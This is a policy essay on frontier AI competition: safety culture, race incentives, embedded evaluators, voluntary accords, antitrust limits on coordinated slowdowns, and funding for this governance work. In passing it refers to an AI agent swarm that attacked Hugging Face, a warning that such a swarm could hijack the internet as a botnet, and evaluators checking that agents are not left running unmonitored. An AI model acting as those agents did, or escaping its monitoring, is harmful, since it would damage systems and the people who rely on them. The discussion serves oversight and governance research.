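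Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. The two accounts also contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company could have a broad rule about confidential information, apply it strictly to people whose work involved sharing information, and sincerely believe that safety had nothing to do with it.

Who is right may not matter much for the culture. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. An employee deciding whether to tell METR about a problem knows that a colleague says he lost his job over how he talked to METR, but does not know exactly what was allowed. The approved lists that followed in November may be an attempt to make that clear, but they also mean that an employee who is not on a list cannot tell Apollo an awkward story without OpenAI finding out.

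### Does safety culture predict safety?

Episodes like these matter more if culture has a measurable effect on accidents. Some of the best data come from the nuclear industry. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from nearly 2,900 employees at 63 sites, almost all of those in the country, with measures of each site's safety performance. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better at the time, and there was some sign that they would also do better afterwards. The relationship was much stronger for some measures than for others.

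This is better evidence than a study of accidents alone, because it includes the plants where little went wrong. It still leaves the cause open. A well-funded plant with new equipment might have both fewer problems and happier staff. Trouble can also damage a culture, or at least what people say about it. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled studies from many workplaces and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. (Safety climate is the usual name for what such surveys measure, the staff's shared view of how much safety matters.)

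*Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (Zohar, 2002) reports an experiment in which some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Senior managers saw the same figures and used them to signal that safety was a priority. The supervisors who received feedback began to talk about safety more, and minor injuries fell in their groups. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change. So managers can change a culture on purpose, at least on a factory floor, and doing so can prevent injuries.

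But minor injuries are common enough to count. The nuclear study likewise measured ordinary performance problems, because reactor disasters are too rare to compare between plants. We can't infer from either result whether a better culture would prevent a catastrophe that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

A similar survey of AI companies would also have too few companies to compare. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or more to be statistically significant by the usual test. With five frontier developers it would have to be about 0.88, and hardly any real relationship between attitudes and accidents would be that strong. Researchers would do better to compare teams within companies, for example by checking whether teams that report more concerns also leave fewer AI agents running without monitoring. This would require a company's permission, and embedded evaluators could carry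 it out.

### The case against the strategy

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that its example encourages rivals to do both. Amodei admits the tension, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Whether the exchange is worth it depends on two quantities. Let a be the proportion by which Anthropic's presence at the frontier raises the risk of catastrophe through faster development, and b the proportion by which the practices it spreads lower that risk:

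Risk with Anthropic ÷ risk without it = (1 + a)(1 − b)

If a is 25 percent, the practices have to remove at least 20 percent of the risk to break even. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate", so that even a rival who copied everything would still be in great danger. Suppose the practices that spread affect only the 30 percent of the risk that comes from misuse, and cut that part in half. Then b is 15 percent, and the ratio is 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.06. Anthropic would have raised the total risk by about 6 percent, even though it had improved every company's practices.

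Someone who thinks careful operations can make AI safe will put b much higher. Amodei thinks they can, and writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz doubts it. Much of their disagreement about strategy is therefore about how hard the technical problem is.

Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic need not lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If following closely meant that a was only 5 percent and b was 10 percent, the ratio would be 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, which is better than in the example above. These numbers are invented, but they show that less acceleration can more than make up for a weaker influence on rivals. Anthropic has not chosen to give up influence in this way. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its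 mission, while Mowshowitz judges that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to companies setting their own rules at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He also thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. The history of the pause commitment supports Karpf's prediction that the company will revise its proposals.

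Karpf's best argument is that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without that power, he expects the relationship between evaluators and the company to be closer to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing similar work beside them, they will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away.

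The last of these is plainly true. METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is captured, since METR called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate when Anthropic could have suppressed the review. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods. These precautions address the conflicts of interest that Karpf describes, but the companies still control access.

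Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and his November essay proposes a law. Anthropic has also given itself until December 15 to propose how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. Karpf would answer that a company should not be drafting the rules it will have to obey, however good its intentions.

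### If the careful developers stayed out

Anthropic replies that staying out of AI development would be worse. Amodei argued in September that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In its scaling policy, Anthropic worries that a responsible developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, and that the least careful companies would then decide how fast everyone moved.

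In the formula, this claim means that a is close to zero, because somebody else would soon have built the same models. It is least plausible for the leading company, which in December 2026 is Anthropic.

Anyone can also make this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each founder may have been right about the existing companies, but each also added a competitor, which raises the risk in some models of the race. At most one of them can be the most careful developer, so the argument does not justify the others' speeding up AI development.

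Even if the reply succeeds, it does not justify everything Anthropic does. It is an argument only against leaving the frontier, and a company can stay near the frontier while releasing models later than it could or letting a rival go first. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But since February the scaling policy has contained no commitment that would make it stop, and outsiders cannot check what the company believes. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that example has limits. It says the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer and judge whether each one's safety arguments are good enough.

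## Can agreements and laws change the incentives?

A company that sets an example is at a disadvantage until others follow. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. An agreement or a law could remove the disadvantage by slowing every company at once. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally keep lowering their safety standards to get there first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive in older industries.

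### When rivals can afford to cooperate

In a paper they wrote while working at OpenAI, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe AI safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Cooperating means only that companies keep up an acceptable level of safety work, and they would still compete over everything else.

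Whether a company cooperates depends on p, the chance that its rival will be careful, and on four payoffs:

- a, if both companies are careful
- b, if the company is careful and its rival is not
- c, if the company cuts corners and its rival is careful
- d, if both cut corners

Being careful is the better choice when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In an invented example, a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful (a), 0 if only the company is careful (b), 8 if only the rival is careful (c), and 4 if neither is (d). The company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to be careful too. Adding 2 to a or b, or subtracting 2 from c or d, lowers that threshold to 50 percent. With all four changes, the company should be careful if there is any chance that its rival will be. But if c were 12 and the other payoffs kept their original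 values, the company would do better by being careless even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

Askell and colleagues call the corresponding conditions high trust (p), shared upside (a), low exposure (b), low advantage (c) and shared downside (d). With several rivals, p is the chance that all of them are careful. If a company has three rivals and each is independently 85 percent likely to be careful, p is about 61 percent, which is above the 50 percent threshold but below the original one.

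Of the five, shared downside probably changed most in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. After a disaster on that scale, every developer would face new rules and lose customers, no matter which one had caused it.

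Companies probably also gain more than they used to from exploiting a rival's restraint. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress makes AI development more like a game that companies play only once, with little chance to punish cheating later. AI that speeds up AI research has this effect because it makes a short head start worth more. They also expected close front-runners to find cooperation harder, and the leading American companies are close to one another.

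How much a company loses by waiting depends on what its customers and investors do in the meantime. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without losing much because it had just launched other models, but it would lose more from a year's delay. Askell and colleagues mention that companies could agree in advance to share the winner's profits, so that those who come second lose less. The benefit that companies would share is mostly public confidence, which Altman has said is worth some loss of speed. One company can't secure that confidence alone if voters and legislators judge the industry by its worst member.

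AI companies have a poor record on trust. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about outside evaluators within a day but then delivered less, and Anthropic withdrew its own best-known commitment. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up a little at a time, so that nobody risks much at any step. That is sensible advice for companies that have years to follow it, but those that expect AI to soon take over AI research have more reason to want an outside body that can check on everyone.

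### From a staff statement to principles for a law

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said this effort was needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

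The statement was not binding, although its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. It did make their shared concern public, which John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said was part of why he signed. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei's September essay took its title from the statement and added a plan. The plan starts with embedded evaluators. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Next, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic could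 commit only to the evaluators, because the other steps require rivals and governments to take part.

Altman and Musk replied to the essay quickly and briefly. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", but made no commitment for xAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

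Governments then took some small steps. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement of members of the public who want much more and demand an international agreement to slow AI down.

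In June Amodei called for mandatory tests of four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and thought more aggressive rules might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic says it has begun to follow these principles voluntarily, but they are an early outline with no legal force.

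### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may slow down on its own, and rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can usually research safety together too. A private agreement to improve their products more slowly carries much more legal risk, because customers would lose improvements that competition would have given them.

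Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court did not accept safety as a reason to suppress competition.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to Stan, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people a slowdown might harm. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the public replies as acceptance. They do not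 claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies can answer that publicly agreeing on a goal is different from agreeing on what each of them will do. "Dario is right" includes no date or limit. But the plaintiffs also use Amodei's remark that companies would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. If that argument succeeds, an executive who asks whether a safety agreement is legal makes the company easier to sue. Even if it fails, company lawyers now have a good reason to keep future discussions vague.

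Amodei wants a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety discussions. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. Constantin points out that this would not be enough in Europe. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, the only informal protection it has written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

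Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A broad exemption could hide ordinary collusion over prices or launch dates. Safety talks would be fairly easy to defend under a narrow exemption that covered incident reports, security and test methods, excluded anything about prices or customers, and required an official to be present.

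They would also leave out the pace of development, which Amodei most wants to discuss. A statute limiting the pace would work better, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but a president's signature on a voluntary promise does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

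### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A limit on model releases is easy to check, but a company can obey it while using a stronger model internally to build the next one. Inspectors can count chips, but a count doesn't show whether the chips are training models or serving customers. Limiting the speed of progress itself would address the danger most directly and would also be the hardest to enforce.

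A legal cap on the speed of AI progress would be hard to enforce because speed is hard to measure precisely. In October, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If a law had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's central estimate would be over the cap, but a company could contest any fine because the range includes speeds below it. With proportionally the same uncertainty, the estimate would have to reach about 2.3 times the earlier rate before the whole range was above the cap. Companies could therefore go about 50% faster than the law allowed before anyone could prove it.

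Rules about procedure are easier to check. An evaluator inside a company can see whether staff ran a required test or left a group of agents unmonitored, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. Rivals also need to learn the result. An evaluator could tell them whether the company had kept to the rules without revealing trade secrets such as how it trains its models, and they would then have less reason to suspect it of breaking the rules.

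Askell and colleagues add that an agreement has to be clear enough for its members to tell when one of them has broken it. A promise to take "adequate time" to align a model is too vague, while a promise not to begin the next training run until an evaluator has signed a specified report is clear enough, although a company could keep it and still be going too fast. Violations are harder to detect in agreements between states. Some governments have rejected strict rules on autonomous weapons on the grounds that the weapons are difficult to monitor, and they could say the same about AI.

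### Does restraint protect the leaders?

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has argued that restraint protects the companies already in the lead. American critics suspect something similar. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down, and that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its public offering. Amodei's own proposal gives some support to this suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and his plan includes both talks with China and continued export controls.

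Who gains depends on the design of the limit. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader at today's speed. If both slow to half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead doubles. If the limit applies only above a certain level of capability, the leader slows down first. When the rival reaches that level three months later, the leader is only half as far ahead in capability as it would have been without the limit. Both then move at half speed, so the lead stays at three months. The *Global Times* has a point about the first kind of limit, but the second kind does not lengthen the lead.

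Rules can also favour large companies by imposing fixed costs. An audit and security programme that costs $100 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, and 20 percent at one that earns $500 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, but that leaves some capable models outside the rules.

The suspicion does not explain why the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed the July statement, since they had little to gain from freezing an order in which their companies were behind. Karpf disputes Amodei's authority to write the rules, but he does not defend the race. He thinks a handful of unrestrained companies chasing market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

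A proposal can reduce the danger even if it benefits the person who makes it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a more concentrated industry can be safer, though customers might pay more and a few executives would hold more power. It would be easier to trust the leaders' motives if they backed rules that put them at a disadvantage, such as a speed limit that applies only at the frontier, or fines that they would be the first to pay.

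### Whom each measure binds

| Measure | Who is bound | Penalty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Embarrassment | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027; none for finishing an audit |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies that signed | Embarrassment | None |
| Liability | Any developer that a court can reach | Damages, up to what the company can pay | None; a claim follows the harm |
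| Self-regulator like the nuclear industry's | Its members | Pressure from peers, with a government regulator behind it | Regular inspections |
| Law on Amodei's five principles | Frontier developers in the country that passes it | Whatever the law sets | None yet |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as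 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies accepted then. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

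The Accord is still more useful than it was in September because it now has dates. In January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain itself. But the auditors' findings go to the company's own board, so rivals never see them and have no more reason to trust the company than before. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, has not signed it, and neither has any Chinese developer.

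The November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes some governments and companies that the Accord does not. The Next Web reported that France, Canada and four other countries signed it, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts may be the most valuable part, because a company that hears about a rival's accident can look for the same fault in its own systems.

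Liability applies even to companies that have signed no agreement, and it doesn't require inspections. Its weakness is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to lose only $10 billion and will base its precautions on that smaller figure. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could cover. Liability therefore suits accidents that a company could pay for and survive, but the worst accidents need rules that apply before they happen.

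### What the nuclear operators did

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and helps their operators share good practice. The utilities had a selfish reason to set it up, because another accident anywhere in the country might have turned the public and the government against every reactor. Each company therefore had a stake in how the worst-run plant was managed. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, the shared downside was very large.

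Askell and colleagues compare INPO with Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the American chemical industry. Observers generally consider INPO more successful. One likely reason is that INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose serious penalties.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two bodies can reinforce each other. In 1987 the commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that their senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. INPO knew how a well-run plant operates and could embarrass managers in front of their peers, while the commission had the power to keep the plant shut.

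An AI version would need every frontier developer as a member, inspectors with access to training as well as finished models, and an agency that could stop a training run or a release if a member ignored the inspectors' findings. The Accord provides some of the inspection but doesn't give anyone the power to stop a run or a release.

Even a faithful copy of INPO would face harder conditions than INPO did. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so a careful one lost no customers to a careless neighbour, and plant managers could visit one another without giving away anything a competitor could use. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn a great deal at Anthropic. Using independent evaluators avoids that problem but loses some of the pressure of being judged by peers. Nuclear engineers also knew much more about what makes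 a reactor safe than anyone knows about what would make a superintelligence safe.

INPO is therefore good evidence that an industry can police itself after a frightening accident despite competing interests, if a regulator backs it. It is weaker evidence that companies in a close race would do the same.

### What research contributed

Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies in 2019: correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards. Versions of most of them appeared in 2026, and the paper even lists outsiders' visits to a laboratory as one form of openness. The paper anticipated these developments well, but that does not show that it caused them.

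The measures themselves probably have other origins. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was bank supervision. The layers of the Accord resemble the "three lines of defence" that banks use to manage risk, with a board committee on top. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, had proposed that model for AI companies in 2022, but whoever drafted the Accord could just as easily have taken it from finance. Some of the theory, such as Fudenberg and Koh's two models, followed executives' statements rather than prompting them.

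Ideas may have spread through people instead. Jack Clark, whom Askell and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, later co-founded Anthropic and signed the July statement. Askell also joined Anthropic. Nobody knows how differently the company would have behaved without them.

The clearest influence came from an investigation of a single accident. The attack on Hugging Face helped to change Amodei's mind, and he cites METR's investigation when he describes what the agents did. The investigators needed technical skill, and their findings changed what executives thought they stood to lose. This supports research on incentives only if the term includes people who can analyse a model's behaviour.

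Antitrust is an area where more work would have been useful. In 2019, Askell and colleagues noted that joint research between AI companies would have to comply with competition law, and they cited forthcoming work on a form of self-regulation that would comply. Seven years later, executives were still asking for a waiver, and consumers were suing them. Another theory of why companies race would not have helped, but a lawyer might have, by spending those years drafting a narrow exemption, testing it on competition officials and finding a sponsor in Congress. That work didn't require knowing what the AI systems of 2026 would be like.

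## How much attention these factors receive, and what the work costs

Nobody did the antitrust work before 2026, which suggests that indirect factors are neglected. Any measure of how neglected they are has to be an estimate, because the main counts of people, papers and money in AI safety have no separate category for competition, incentives or safety culture.

### People, papers and money

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess at the number of staff at each. One reader noticed that every revision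 had raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the current figures could be too low by 50 to 100 percent. There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026. If both groups kept growing at the post's estimated yearly rates of 21 and 30 percent, they would now be about 730 and 650.

The share of papers about safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) gives about 12 percent for 2025 at a similar set of conferences, but it includes work on discrimination and hate speech, which Silva classes as ethics. Silva's safety and ethics papers together make up 12.4 percent of the 2025 total, so the difference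 probably comes mostly from how the two papers define safety.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The estimate still circulates. It was reasonable for 2023, when Silva's figure was 1.5 percent, but it is now out of date.

Little of this growth has been in governance research, at least at these conferences. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 28 fall under technical governance and policy: 21 on policy, 6 on strategy and forecasting, and 1 on the welfare of AI systems. Even if all 27 papers on policy, strategy and forecasting were about competition or incentives, they would be 1.2 percent of safety papers. But researchers who study institutions mostly publish in law reviews, economics journals and think-tank reports, so this count is better evidence about machine learning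 conferences than about governance research.

Money is the hardest to divide by type of work. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and has since increased its giving substantially. Longview reports in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it directed more than $50 million in 2025 to reducing catastrophic and existential risks, though not only those from AI. Its recent policy grants included support for talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. These sums can't simply be added up. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its own totals are often best guesses and count some money twice because funders give to one another.

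There seems to be no public total for grants on competition, incentives or safety culture. The closest thing to a funding category for them is in a call for governance projects that closed in January 2026. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the call's six subjects included international cooperation, legal liability, and company policies that improve internal safety practices. So at least one major funder was willing to pay for such work, but the call doesn't show how much the funder spent on each subject.

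### Estimating the share for indirect factors

The headcount lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff between them. The totals below show the number of staff under each of the author's labels.

| Label | Organisations | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | 4% |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 2 | 6 | 1% |

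Neither a strict nor a loose count of the people working on indirect factors is very useful. The strict count is six, because only the last row is wholly about an indirect factor. Almost any rule for AI companies changes their incentives, so a loose count would include all 489 people.

One way to narrow the range is to use the share of another kind of governance work that addresses these factors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had scored how fully each document dealt with 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", which covers races between developers or states. The model found that risk in 251 documents (37 percent) and specific measures against it in only 41 (6 percent).

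If people at the non-technical organisations divided their time among topics in the same proportions as these documents, between 6 and 37 percent of it would go to competition. That is equivalent to about 30 to 180 people, roughly 10 to 60 of them at organisations labelled as research. At an assumed $200,000 each, those 10 to 60 people would cost $2 million to $12 million a year.

This is a rough guess, and its weakest step is using officials' documents to infer how researchers spend their time. It also leaves out safety culture, which was not among the 24 risks. The labels are loose too. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40 staff, counts as governance although it publishes a good deal of research. The headcount covers only organisations devoted to AI safety, so it omits the university economists who built most of the recent models of the race. A reader commenting on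 *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to a "gigantic literature" in social science on governing AI. If even a small part of that literature is about competition or incentives, the true number of researchers could be well above 60.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about.

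For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual, and once assuming companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
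|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics ranked second, tied with two other risks to two decimal places. The top four scores were within 0.02 of each other, so the exact rank means little, but the experts who rated competition clearly put it among the worst risks. These were the 68 of the 272 experts who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most popular choices.

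The categories also overlap. If a company rushes out a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the deaths could count under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons, so the scores can't be added together. One expert raised their score for competition after deciding that quite severe harms could be traced back to it. A high score may therefore mean that competition makes other risks worse, as people who work on indirect factors believe.

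The last column gives only a hint about tractability, because the study did not ask how tractable any risk is. Precautions lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by about ten points, the same as for dangerous capabilities, although competition started five points lower. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger falls might reflect risks that had further to fall, but that can't explain why competition fell as much as dangerous capabilities. However, the margin of error on each starting figure is about five points, different groups of experts rated the two risks, and nobody specified what the precautions were.

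The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) most responsible for nearly every risk. They thought users and the wider public were the most vulnerable and much less able to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues connect this mismatch to the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019.

Federal documents mention competition often but, given this ranking, discuss it in little detail. It was the fourth most mentioned of the 24 risks, but only 16 percent of the documents that raised it went into detail, compared with 40 percent for failures of governance. Many officials in Washington talk of winning a race, so it may be easier to mention the danger than to propose a limit. The lack of detail supports the claim that competition is neglected, but not the claim that research can change it.

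### What the work costs

The most obvious drawback of work on competition and culture is that it takes people away from technical research. Ten people are less than 2 percent of the technical field, but they may be its best ten, and a good manager or grantmaker is hard to replace in either field.

This cost depends on where the recruits come from. Work on safety culture needs people who can run surveys, interviews and audits, and few technical safety researchers do any of these. In Silva's data, 1.1 percent of safety papers include a study of people and 0.4 percent include an audit, compared with 10.5 and 4.9 percent of AI ethics papers. The two communities rarely mix. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that fewer than a tenth used terms from both fields. A funder who hired from AI ethics, economics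 or industrial safety would take nobody away from technical safety research, but would still need money for the salaries.

Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If that happened, there would be much less need to choose between two fields that together employ little more than a thousand people.

A second cost arises only if the work succeeds in slowing AI down. People would then wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year, and that a policy delays it by one year. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if:

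reduction in the chance of catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe > 5 million

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the policy has to lower its chance by only about 0.06 percentage points to justify the delay. If it would kill 50 million, the policy has to lower its chance by 10 points. If it would kill one million, the threshold for the Delphi study's top category, no reduction could justify the delay. So someone worried mainly about extinction should accept long delays for small gains in safety, while someone worried about large but survivable accidents should be much more reluctant to accept them. Many measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, need not cause any delay.

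Credibility is harder to measure. Researchers who publicly criticise a developer may lose the access they need to study it, and those who stay friendly may be too gentle. Officials remember warnings that seem not to have come true. A White House adviser, for example, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Hendrycks and Woodside advised people who wanted machine learning researchers' attention to contribute much more than they complained. Their advice is a reason to do at least some technical work, because it makes those researchers more willing to listen to everything else.

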